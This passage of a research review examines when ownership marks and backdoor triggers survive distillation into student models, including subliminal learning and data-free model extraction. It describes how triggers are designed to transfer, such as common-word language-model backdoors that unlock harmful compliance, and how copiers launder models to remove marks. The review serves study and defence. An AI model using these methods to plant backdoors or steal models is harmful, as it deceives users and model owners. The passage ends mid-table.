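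They then looked for this effect in published marks. Teachers with MEA-Defender misclassified 4.7 percent of their own CIFAR-10 training images, and those with the margin-based mark misclassified 11.5 percent. Removing these images from the queries cut the students' trigger accuracy from 87.8 to 30.4 percent for MEA-Defender and from 78.6 to 53.4 percent for the margin-based mark. Much of the students' trigger accuracy therefore came from learning the teachers' mistakes on ordinary images. A copier with reliable labels could filter out these mistakes without knowing anything about the mark.

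Zhu and colleagues' own mark relies on correct answers instead. The owner uses an image generator to make pictures whose class is obvious but which ordinary classifiers get wrong, and trains the marked model to get them right. The owner also trains the model to be easy to imitate, with softened probabilities and answers that stay stable when something covers a small part of the image. As a control, the owner keeps a second set of difficult pictures that the marked model still gets wrong. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two sets, so being good at difficult pictures in general does not raise a rival model's score. Unmarked models scored between −1 and 0.2 percent.

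Students scored 88 percent on CIFAR-10, 83 on CIFAR-100 and 68 on Imagenette. In a cross-architecture test on CIFAR-10 with an EfficientNetV2 teacher, a ResNet-18 student scored 80 percent and an EfficientNetV2 student scored 81. Further training on perturbed images weakened the mark in the CIFAR-10 model to 55.7 percent and lowered the model's accuracy by about five points, to 88.9 percent.

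## Backdoor experiments on when a trigger reaches the student

Trigger-based marks and malicious backdoors work the same way and differ only in purpose. Both the owner of a marked model and an attacker who publishes a backdoored one hope that the hidden rule will pass to students, the owner to identify them and the attacker to make other people's students misbehave. Security researchers have therefore studied when a trigger passes from teacher to student, and some of their experiments vary one factor at a time. Their trigger is usually a small change that works on any input, such as an added word or a stamped patch, and every triggered input has the same prearranged response. Their "attack success rate" is the same measure as a mark's trigger accuracy.

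### Queries without the trigger

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* describes tests of six published backdoors in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, usually a rare word or an unusual phrase. The researchers then trained a clean copy of Llama 2, the student, to match each backdoored teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The teachers had complied with 10 to 93 percent of triggered harmful requests, while the students complied with 0.7 to 5.7 percent, hardly more than without a trigger. Because several teachers had weak backdoors, the most informative result comes from the teacher that complied with 93 percent, whose student complied with 2 percent. Each trigger's words appear in either about 1 percent of Alpaca's instructions or none.

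Image classifiers behave the same way. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) put four well-known triggers into ImageNet classifiers and distilled them with ordinary photographs. Trigger accuracy fell from at least 97.7 percent in the ResNet-50 teachers to between 0.1 and 0.8 percent in the ResNet-18 students. Random guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1 percent.

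They also looked for the cause inside the teachers. For each backdoor, they picked the four channels (features that a layer computes) that contributed most to the prearranged answer, then measured how much those channels contributed when the network processed 20,000 ordinary images. On average, these channels ranked between the 1st and the 21st percentile of all channels. This supports the assumption Yang and colleagues made in 2019 that trigger answers depend on largely separate parts of the network.

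### Queries that contain parts of the trigger

The researchers who tested the six old backdoors also designed one that passes to students. Its trigger is three words that are each common in the expected queries but seldom occur together. The full trigger almost never appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But even one of the words shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the prearranged behaviour, and the student can learn this shift from ordinary prompts.

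The clearest results come from teachers that answered in French when the trigger was present:

| Teacher and student | Teacher's trigger accuracy | Student's trigger accuracy | Student's French answers without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

Mistral learned the rule even though it is a different company's model. For harmful requests, however, the trigger made almost no difference. The Mistral student complied with 20.7 percent of them with the trigger and 21.1 percent without it. Distillation had weakened its safety training in general, which would give an owner no evidence of copying.

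To test whether the common words cause the transfer, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the three, then put them back step by step. The student reacted more strongly to the full trigger as it trained on more of these instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because these are by far the most frequent.

The designer of such a trigger has to guess what the queries will be. With words chosen for Alpaca, students complied with 23.9 percent of triggered harmful requests after distillation on Alpaca, but only 7.8 percent after distillation on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Choosing words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and a programming dataset together raised the ShareGPT figure to 59.9 percent but lowered the Alpaca figure to 16.9 percent. An owner who marks a model this way would also have to choose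 words without knowing which data a remover will use.

### Sampled text compared with full probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026) compares the two kinds of output on identical text. The teachers were two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each learned from about a thousand examples to answer any request containing a trigger with one fixed refusal sentence. The triggers were the invented word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a combination of the words "name", "difference" and "many".

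The researchers had each teacher answer 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public dataset. One set of students learned from the text of the answers (sequence distillation). Another learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at every position in the same text (logit distillation). Two more sets learned in the same two ways from lists of numbers that the teacher had continued.

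With the composite trigger, the teachers refused 99 and 100 percent of triggered prompts. Students trained on the Dolly text refused 1.1 percent on average, and students trained on the probabilities refused 57.5 percent. The table shows refusals after logit distillation on Dolly for all four triggers:

| Student | BadMagic | 86465 | 19152 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% | 69.0% |
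| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 17.0% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 56.5% |

The average is 31.0 percent over all four triggers and 22 percent over the three rare ones. No student trained on Dolly text exceeded 3 percent with any trigger. Both sets of students were trained on the same text, so the difference must come from the type of output.

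The teacher's probabilities contain more information about a trigger than its sampled answers do. Suppose the teacher begins 0.1 percent of its answers with an apology, but 1 percent when the question contains the word "many". Among a hundred sampled answers to such questions, about one will begin with an apology, and the student may never learn the pattern. In logit distillation, the student trains on the raised probability all hundred times.

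The 22 percent for rare triggers conflicts with the earlier Llama 2 result, where logit distillation passed on almost nothing. One possible reason is that the students learned to refuse any prompt that looks malformed, not just those containing the trigger. In 14 of 60 refusals with rare triggers, the Qwen3-1.7B students gave the odd string as the reason, for example by suggesting that 19152 was a mistyped year. Testing prompts with other odd strings would have settled this, but the experiment compared only prompts with and without the trigger. It also used a single training run for most conditions.

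No student ever produced the prearranged sentence word for word, so an owner who looked for it would have found nothing. The percentages count refusals in any wording, as judged by another language model, which agreed with human labels in 98 percent of a sample of 50. Access to token probabilities might help an owner. On triggered prompts, the typical probability per token of the prearranged sentence was 4 percent in the unmodified Gemma-4B, 56 percent in the student trained on probabilities and 25 percent in the student trained on text. The 25 percent may reflect a trace of the backdoor that survived sequence distillation. But training on Dolly answers alone could also have made such a sentence more likely, and the study has no student of a clean teacher for this comparison.

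Knowledge of a benchmark spread much more easily. The researchers fine-tuned other teachers on either GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or the easier ARC-Challenge, then distilled them through the same four channels. None of the distillation data contained benchmark questions. Average scores rose through every channel, by 1.9 to 4.8 points on GPQA and by 1.9 to 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge, although a few students did not improve. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a three-point gain is about six more correct answers and could be luck in any one student.

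ARC-Challenge provides stronger evidence for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B. After sequence distillation on Dolly, the student scored 57.3 percent with a teacher trained on the benchmark and 49.2 percent with a clean teacher. Benchmark training probably changes a teacher's answers in many places, while a trigger rule changes them mainly where the trigger or part of it occurs.

### Ordinary images that already fit the trigger

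Image researchers found another way to expose a student to the trigger without altering the student's data. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used image contrast as the trigger. The researchers gave a wrong label to the 1 percent of training images with the most extreme contrast, and the teacher learned to associate high contrast with that class. An attacker can then activate the backdoor by increasing the contrast of any picture. Every normal photo collection contains some high-contrast images, so the teacher's answers expose the student to this association.

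On CIFAR-10, trigger accuracy was 99.7 percent in the teacher, a ResNet-18 variant, 99.5 percent in a student with the same architecture, and 99.8 percent in a GoogLeNet student. For four older triggers, accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.9 percent in students with these two architectures.

Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in October 2026. They choose a feature $\phi(x)$ that a program can read from an image and write back into it, such as the 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner or the lowest spatial frequencies, which describe broad areas of light and dark. They then search the training images for a value $p^*$ that many of them come close to. An image fits the rule $R$ if

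$$R(x) = 1 \quad\text{when}\quad d(\phi(x), p^*) < t,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $t$ is set so that a chosen share of images fits, 5 percent for the corner and 3 percent for the frequencies. The attacker relabels those images as the target class and trains the teacher. Writing $p^*$ into any other image later activates the backdoor.

Their condition for transfer through clean data is that the probability of $R(x)=1$ among the student's queries is not negligible. Of 100,000 ordinary photographs, about 5,000 would fit the corner rule, while none would carry a conventional stamped trigger. In the coverage bound, the method raises the share of triggers among the queries from zero to about 0.05.

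The rule transferred from the ResNet-50 teachers to students of three designs. Two of these were EfficientNetV2-B0, a convolutional network from a different family, and DeiT-Tiny, a transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches.

| Trigger | Teacher | ResNet-18 student | EfficientNetV2-B0 student | DeiT-Tiny student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 99.95% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 88.4% |
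| Low frequencies | 100% | 96.7% | 84.6% | 96.2% |

Both rules made the teacher less accurate on ordinary images. Its accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 73.1 with the corner rule and to 74.6 with the frequency rule. Training the student on true labels as well counteracts the backdoor. With another pair of networks, lowering the weight on the teacher's answers from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the student's trigger accuracy for the corner rule from 94.8 to 52.5 percent, though the frequency rule still reached 94.8. A copier with reliable labels could also remove the images that the teacher gets wrong. This filter weakened two ownership marks in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

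Lee and colleagues tested the condition by changing the queries. After distillation on COCO, a different photo collection, both triggers still worked 100 percent of the time. With photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, they worked 95 and 100 percent of the time when the target class was included, and never when it was left out. The researchers take this failure as evidence that the trigger needs support in the data. But images of other classes also fit the rule, so leaving out one class should not remove every example of it. The triggers could equally have failed because a student that never trains on the target class has little reason to answer with it.

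### A trigger that leaves traces in other answers

A trigger can reach the student even if no query contains it. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) start with a normally trained image classifier and create a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then fine-tune the classifier to assign images with the pattern to one class, using a learning rate (the size of each training step) one hundredth of the original. Students learn only from images without the pattern, with equal weight on the true labels and the teacher's probabilities at temperature 5. The teacher was a ResNet-34, and ImageNet-50 is a selection of 50 ImageNet classes.

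| Student | CIFAR-10: unmarked / marked teacher | ImageNet-50: unmarked / marked teacher |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 3.7% / 97.5% | 2.5% / 81.4% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 3.4% / 93.1% | 2.6% / 69.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.6% / 99.2% | 2.4% / 75.9% |

Students of unmarked teachers serve as a control, which many other studies lack. Students of marked teachers scored less than one point below these controls in accuracy.

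The slow fine-tuning was essential. On CIFAR-10, with a MobileNet-V2 student, Wang and Zhao varied only the learning rate:

| Fine-tuning learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's trigger accuracy | Student's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 100% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 89.5% | 100% | 33.5% |
| 0.0001 | 87.2% | 99.9% | 97.4% |

All three teachers responded almost perfectly to the pattern, so testing them for it could not have shown which backdoor would reach the student. Wang and Zhao suggest that large steps produce a separate response to the pattern, while small steps gradually change features that the network also uses for clean images. The teachers' falling accuracy fits this explanation.

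The trigger behavior seems to pass to the student mostly through the teacher's small probabilities. The student's trigger accuracy was 97.4 percent at distillation temperature 5 but 21.1 percent at temperature 1. It was 18.5 percent when the teacher's probabilities received only a tenth of the weight. A student trained only on the teacher's top labels would probably learn little of the trigger behavior.

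The backdoor was also fragile. When Wang and Zhao applied a published defence before distillation, retraining the teacher with a small clean dataset, the student's trigger accuracy was 3.3 percent. Its accuracy on the normal task was 85.7 percent, 2.2 points below the original marked teacher's, so this would count as a successful removal under Lukas and colleagues' five-point rule.

### Queries that contain the whole trigger

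Some attackers can slip triggered prompts into the data that others use for distillation. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) varied the number of these prompts. Their teacher models refused with a fixed sentence when a prompt contained the string "tq". They distilled the teachers into smaller models of the same families on 3,000 prompts, and tested each student with "tq" and six other two-letter strings. When the data contained no triggered prompts, students from all three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) reacted to "tq" no more than to the other strings.

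When 60 prompts ended in "tq", the Qwen student still did not learn the rule. When 150 prompts (5 percent) did, it refused 95 percent of prompts that ended in "tq", but also 44 percent of those that ended in another string. It refused 4.5 percent of prompts with no added string.

The type of teacher output mattered less once the triggers were in the data. Sumit and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for the other strings from the rate for "tq". The difference was 51 points in Qwen students trained on both text and probabilities and 40 points in those trained on text alone. It was 1 point in those trained without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the fixed refusal for triggered prompts.

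In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller difference between training on sampled text and training on full probabilities. Their triggers were natural but uncommon words, such as "procure" in place of "order", which appeared in 2 percent of the queries. Teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B. Students trained on sampled text complied with 56.7 percent of triggered harmful requests and students trained on full probabilities with 61.7 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

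In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This raised the figure to 89.2 percent, but these students also complied with 15.8 percent of requests without the trigger, about twice the rate of the other students.

Fu and colleagues then averaged the teacher's log-probabilities during on-policy distillation for each pair of prompts that differed only in the trigger, so the two prompts got the same training signal. The difference between the student's responses to triggered and clean prompts almost disappeared. This is direct evidence that the student learns the rule from differences in the teacher's answers.

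### Exposure, output type, size and architecture

In these experiments, whether a trigger reaches the student depends mostly on whether the mark changes the teacher's answers to the queries that the student learns from. The simplest way to change those answers is to include the trigger in the queries, but common words, natural image features and slow fine-tuning also change them. Wang and Zhao's learning-rate test is the strongest evidence, because the student's trigger accuracy went from 3.6 to 97.4 percent while the queries, output type and both architectures stayed the same.

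How much the output type matters depends on how much of the trigger the queries contain. If they contain only parts of it, training the student on full probabilities instead of text can raise transfer from almost none to strong. Text alone is nearly enough when the queries contain whole triggers.

The effect of student size is harder to judge. In the October 2026 study of Qwen and Gemma, the smaller student in each family kept less of every backdoor after logit distillation on Dolly. Averaged over the four triggers, refusal rates were 54 percent for Gemma-4B and 31 percent for Gemma-2B, and 28 and 11 percent for the larger and smaller Qwen students. But the larger students also started from the same base weights as their teachers, which can help hidden traits pass to a student (subliminal learning). Size may therefore explain only part of the gap.

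Architecture had the smallest effect. Replacing a ResNet student with a transformer weakened the corner trigger by 8 points and the frequency trigger by less than one. Changing the architecture alone would therefore not reliably remove these backdoors.

### What attack studies can hide from an owner

Attackers may be able to plant triggered prompts in a public dataset, but an owner cannot plant them in the data that someone else chooses for laundering a model. The results for queries with whole triggers are therefore weak evidence about laundering. Those experiments more closely resemble extraction through an API, where the provider can change some of its answers, as DAWN does.

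Attack studies also tend to count any reaction to the trigger as a success, even if other inputs cause it too. A Qwen student that refuses 44 percent of prompts with a wrong string is dangerous, but its refusal after "tq" is weak evidence of which model the student was distilled from. Owners need to test similar strings that are not the key, and to test the key in the right position. Sumit and colleagues' Gemma teachers often refused when "tq" was in the middle of a prompt, even though their training placed it only at the end. The students refused 85 to 88 percent of the time when it was at the end, but only 10 to 14 percent when it was in the middle.

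Some triggers work on models that nobody has marked. Wang and Zhao rebuilt ADBA, an earlier attack designed to survive distillation, and tested its trigger on an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave the prearranged answer for 94.4 percent of the images. This might not matter to an attacker, but an owner who used the trigger to detect copies would accuse innocent developers.

The single target class also limits the evidence. An unrelated ten-class model that puts most triggered images into one class has a one-in-ten chance of matching a randomly drawn target. The owner would need at least three separate triggers with independently drawn classes to reduce that chance to one in a thousand, and each might lower accuracy further.

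Attack studies can also make a mark look weaker than it is. A trigger that works 3 percent of the time is of little use to an attacker, but on ImageNet it could still identify a copy if students of unmarked teachers stay near the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

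## Experiments on hidden traits when teacher and student differ

Some students in the backdoor experiments started from the same base weights as their teachers. Such students can pick up traits that are never mentioned in their training data, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. If it also occurred between different networks, a model might leave recognisable traces in a student of any architecture.

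### The original experiment and its theorem

The researchers instructed a language model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on these lists, without the instruction about owls, and this student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

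Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment using Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The student named cats in 91.1 percent of its answers. A control student trained on lists from a teacher without the preference did so in 2.9 percent, about the same as the original model.

The original paper also contains a theorem, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the visible outputs, the ones that the student learns to match, with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's visible outputs have then changed by about $J\Delta$. A student that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs moves its weights by

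$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that rewards praise of owls, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

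Suppose a network has two weights, its visible output is $w_1 + w_2$, and its trait is $w_1$. Raising the teacher's $w_1$ by 1 raises its visible output by 1. Training the student on that output for one step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises both of its weights by 0.1, so its trait grows too. In a network of another design, the visible output could also be $w_1 + w_2$ while the trait is $w_1 - w_2$. The same step would leave that trait unchanged.

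The theorem assumes identical starting weights, and therefore identical architectures, and changes small enough for the linear approximation. It covers only the student's first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on handwritten digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55 percent of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs. Its training steps were almost at right angles to those that would have taught it digits, but 78 percent of them had a small component in that direction. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of guessing.

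Even when teacher and student start with the same weights, a trait passes on only if it affects the visible outputs. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student only on the teacher's digit scores for pictures of digits. The student made this error about 41 percent as often as its teacher in a very narrow network, but almost never in small convolutional networks. Likewise, a student trained only on answers to ordinary queries picks up an ownership mark only if the mark affects those answers.

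### Why a new architecture seemed to remove hidden traits

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, but early experiments suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In a digit test by Li and colleagues, students reached 75.2 percent accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 percent when they did not.

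Research on the mechanism also suggests that hidden traits transfer less well between different models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activations. Training on number lists written by the teacher gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, and adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting lists written by a Qwen teacher.

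Another explanation is that the signal lies in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these tokens out of training eliminated the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened the effect, which suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections in one particular set of weights.

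On this view, distilling a model into a new architecture would remove its hidden traits along with its weight-based marks. One exception was a variant called phantom transfer, which passed preferences between model families through answers to ordinary instructions. But Feng and colleagues note that human readers and language models could often identify the preference from those answers, so the signal was not fully hidden.

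### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo disproved the strict version of this view in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found that preferences can pass through lists of numbers between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, although the effect is much weaker.

A language model's main training, on a large text collection, starts from random weights, and fine-tuning then starts from the trained weights. The teacher and student in the owl experiment shared both starting points. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues used variants of the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training texts, or both. They found that the published variants meant to differ only in random weights did not, so they trained their own. They also used Pythia-410M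 and several versions of OLMo with about a billion parameters.

None of these models had learned to follow instructions, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the filtered lists. The student's score was the average probability it gave to that animal after 50 other phrases.

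For each combination of teacher model, student model and training settings, Tang and colleagues trained a control student on lists from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. For each pair of models and each animal, they took the highest score among all the controls and counted the students of biased teachers that exceeded it. They chose this test because averaging can hide a weak effect that appears only with some settings.

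Some students will exceed every control by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers grouped runs with the same models and settings, randomly picked one run in each group to serve as the control, and counted again, repeating this 20,000 times. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 of 5,520 students had exceeded every control. The count was above 229 in only 5 percent of the random relabellings and never reached 774.

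The table shows the main results. The chance level is the share of students that random relabelling exceeded only 5 percent of the time.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance level | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia-160M, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia-160M, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 4% | 1.9 points |
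| Pythia-160M, both different | 19% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 points |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo-1B, different random weights and data | 37% | 5% | 2.5 points |

The medians exclude every student that did not beat the controls. For transfers between Pythia and OLMo, this excluded 86 percent of students, so a typical cross-architecture student showed no clear trace of the preference.

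The rows also combine different animals. The tests across size and architecture used only a preference for dogs, which passed on more strongly than preferences for other animals in most of the Pythia tests. For dogs, the median gain was 49.0 points within the same Pythia model, 2.1 points from Pythia to OLMo and 4.3 points from OLMo to Pythia. The gain was 5.6 points between Pythia models that differed in both random weights and data order, so the 0.8 in the table does not mean that changing the architecture helps a preference to pass.

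Starting the teacher and student from the same random weights clearly helped hidden traits transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so those students would be of little use to someone trying to remove ownership marks. Pythia and OLMo split text into tokens in similar ways, so these tests do not cover students with very different vocabularies.

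### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues found that the advantage of shared weights disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities through on-policy distillation on ordinary text. All the Pythia-160M students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than their controls did, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. Across different sizes and families, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs. In all four failures, the teacher had at least a billion parameters and the student was Pythia-160M. Someone who wants a small, cheap copy of a large model without its watermark would use this kind of pair.

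These students could pick up the trait without relying on hidden traces, because the teacher's probabilities still included the probability of "bear" at every position, even though the researchers had removed animal names from the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving 43 animal names out of the calculation sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the effect is therefore ordinary logit distillation.

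For number lists, part of the signal can lie in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching the frequencies of the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists, which removed any relation between neighbouring numbers. Students trained on these numbers still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the usual preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models. Frequencies do not depend on shared weights, so they could help explain transfer between different models, but in these tests the teacher and student had the same base model.

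### Why a preference is not an ownership mark

A preference for dogs does not identify a model's owner, because unrelated models can have it too. Before any fine-tuning, the OLMo models gave dogs and elephants probabilities between 1.7 and 3.8 percent. That spread is as large as the median gain of 2.1 points among the OLMo students that beat every control. Tang and colleagues could detect such small gains because they had matched controls and thousands of runs, but an owner usually has one suspect model and does not know how its developer trained it.

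An owner could try to build a mark from many preferences, for example by taking 20 pairs of options, such as oak and maple, picking one from each pair at random and training the teacher to favour it. An unrelated model would have a 50 percent chance of matching each choice and a 0.13 percent chance of matching 17 or more. However, a gain of two points would rarely reverse a preference the student already has, so a real student might score little better than an unrelated model. None of these studies tested this kind of mark. Dubiński and colleagues did pass part of a trigger rule through number lists, but their teacher and student had the same base model.

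The effect also depends on details that an owner cannot control, such as the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, 13.0 percent with none, and 0.9 percent with Qwen's default. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

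The training method also matters. Feng and colleagues found that a student of a teacher with a preference for cats named cats 87 percent of the time when only a very small set of added weights was trainable, and 3 percent when all its weights were. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to pass on the preference. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found an average gain of 3.0 points across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, though some preferences rose and then fell during training. Keeping the student's output probabilities close to those of its base model early in training reduced the average gain to 0.2 points. Feng and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the weights instead strengthened transfer, so an owner cannot assume that cautious fine-tuning preserves or removes a trait.

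Before relying on subliminal learning, owners would need to show that a secret pattern survives in students that start from random weights, as the new network does in laundering. The language-model students in these experiments had all completed at least part of their main training before they learned from the teacher. When Tang and colleagues used students from only 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run, the students acquired almost none of the preference of teachers from later in the run. The pattern would also have to survive when the remover chooses the queries and training settings, in students that still perform well. Finally, owners would need to measure the false-positive rate on many independently trained models, including some that learned from other teachers' outputs.

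## Distillation with synthetic or unrelated queries

Someone who has taken a model may not have the data its owner trained it on. Companies often keep such data private, and many countries restrict access to face images and medical records. Distillation still needs inputs, and random noise is a poor substitute. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) found that a student trained on a CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs for noise did no better than guessing.

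A copier can instead query the teacher with public data from another field, images from a generator trained against the teacher, or, for language models, prompts written by another model. Under the coverage bound, a mark can disappear when no query is a trigger. But artificial images may resemble triggers more than ordinary photographs do, so a copier without real data may reproduce the mark by accident.

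### Public images and machine-written prompts

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried image classifiers with random photographs unrelated to their task, then trained a new network on the outputs. The copier doesn't need to know the teacher's architecture or even what its classes mean. A bird classifier that receives a picture of a car still spreads its probabilities over the bird species, and over many pictures these probabilities show which visual features it associates with each species. The researchers made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as one of its two extraction attacks.

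The copy's quality depends on the choice of query images. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, Knockoff students reached between 52 and 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy on four datasets. When a clothing classifier was queried with handwritten digits, the student reached 41 percent of its teacher's accuracy.

The network a student starts from may also affect whether a mark survives. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the Knockoff copier builds the student on a public pretrained network. In the benchmark by Lukas and colleagues, students built this way lost most marks.

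For language models, the Llama 2 experiments give some evidence on machine-written prompts, because a language model wrote most of the Alpaca instructions they used. The six older backdoors hardly transferred to the student, but a backdoor with a trigger made of common words could. People who generate such prompts normally ask for varied, natural tasks, so a secret trigger would appear in them only by chance.

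### A generator trained against the teacher

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into images. In data-free distillation, the copier trains it alongside the student, with the opposite aim. Let $G(z)$ be the image made from random numbers $z$, let $T$ and $S$ be the output probabilities of teacher and student, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The objective is

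$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(T(G(z)) \,\|\, S(G(z))\big)\Big].$$

The copier alternates between training the student to agree more with the teacher on the current images and training the generator to produce new images on which the student and teacher disagree more. The student therefore keeps receiving images it can still learn from.

To train the generator, the copier has to know how the disagreement changes when the image changes. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate this exactly for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. Someone who has only an API must change the image slightly, query the teacher again and compare. If $\ell(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, $u$ a random direction of length 1 and $h$ a small step, then

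$$\frac{\ell(x+hu)-\ell(x)}{h}$$

estimates the slope along $u$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so measuring each slope separately would take 3,072 extra queries per image. Estimating slopes for the generator's weights directly would be far more expensive, because it has millions of them. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate the slopes only for the image. They calculate the rest exactly, since the copier owns the generator.

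The students reached 91 to 99 percent of their teachers' accuracy on four datasets without using any real images. With about 100 of the teacher's training images, they reached 97 to 100 percent, and the number of queries fell by a factor of 2 to 24.

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MAZE and a similar method, data-free model extraction, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. An API provider could charge for those queries or notice them, but someone laundering a model they already have can run it themselves and needs only computing time.

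*ZOPGA-KD* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs only the teacher's output scores, not its weights or a generator. Copiers also differ in how they select images, and *D-ADD* (2025) distinguishes methods that maximise disagreement from those that maximise the teacher's confidence. Maximising confidence could also lead a copier to the triggers, because a marked model is often very sure of its prearranged answers.

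### Ten backdoored teachers

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether triggers pass to the student this way. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different published trigger, and distilled them into students less than a third as large. One set of students learned from a generator trained with the basic objective above, using the teacher's weights. Another learned from 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs without triggers. The table gives each student's ordinary accuracy, then its trigger accuracy.

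| Trigger | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
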